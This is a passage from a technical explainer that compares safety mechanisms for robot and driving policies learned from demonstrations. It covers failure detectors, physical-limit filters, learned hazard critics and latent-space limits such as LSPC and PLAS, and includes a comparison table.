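All three set their thresholds using successful runs. For the surgical detector, this limits the probability of a false alarm in a new successful run but not the probability of missing a failure, so a detector that never raised an alarm would meet the same guarantee.

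A safety filter based on physical limits can give a stronger guarantee, but *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that its corrections can push a robot away from the behaviour in its demonstrations. The paper proposes more varied demonstrations to prepare the policy for this. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) instead changes only the robot's speed along the path its policy planned, so the robot stays on that path but can only brake, not swerve.

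In the driving example, the checks would probably differ as follows:

| Check | Close following that many drivers did | Action between two clusters | Unfamiliar scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the latent | Misses it | Often misses it | Misses it |
| Density of the decoded action | Misses it | Catches it if the estimate is accurate | Unreliable |
| Alarm for unfamiliar observations | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
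| Learned hazard critic | Catches it if recorded costs reveal it | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Filter with physical limits | Catches it if a rule covers distance | Catches it if it breaks a rule | Works if the sensors do |

### What a latent limit adds

The latent limit catches the least in this comparison, but unlike the other checks, it needs neither danger labels nor a list of hazards made in advance. LSPC needs recorded costs for its weights but not for its box. This matters because many robot demonstrations come with no record of what was dangerous.

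A limit on the latent also applies during training. In methods such as PLAS, the critic's targets use decoded actions, so the limit can keep many unsupported actions out of those targets. A filter added at deployment can block a bad action, but it can't correct values the critic has already learned from such actions. When a robot practises, the limit also applies from the first episode, before a hazard critic has any experience to learn from.

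An alarm can only signal that something is wrong, and stopping is not always safe for a car in fast traffic. A policy with a latent limit still supplies an action, and some evidence suggests that such actions can remain safe in new settings. Koirala and colleagues trained LSPC on one kind of simulated road and tested it on others with different layouts and traffic. Its average cost stayed within every limit they used.

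The two approaches can also work together. If the recordings are mostly safe, a filter should need to correct a policy less often when the policy is held close to them, and so should less often push it into states outside its training data.
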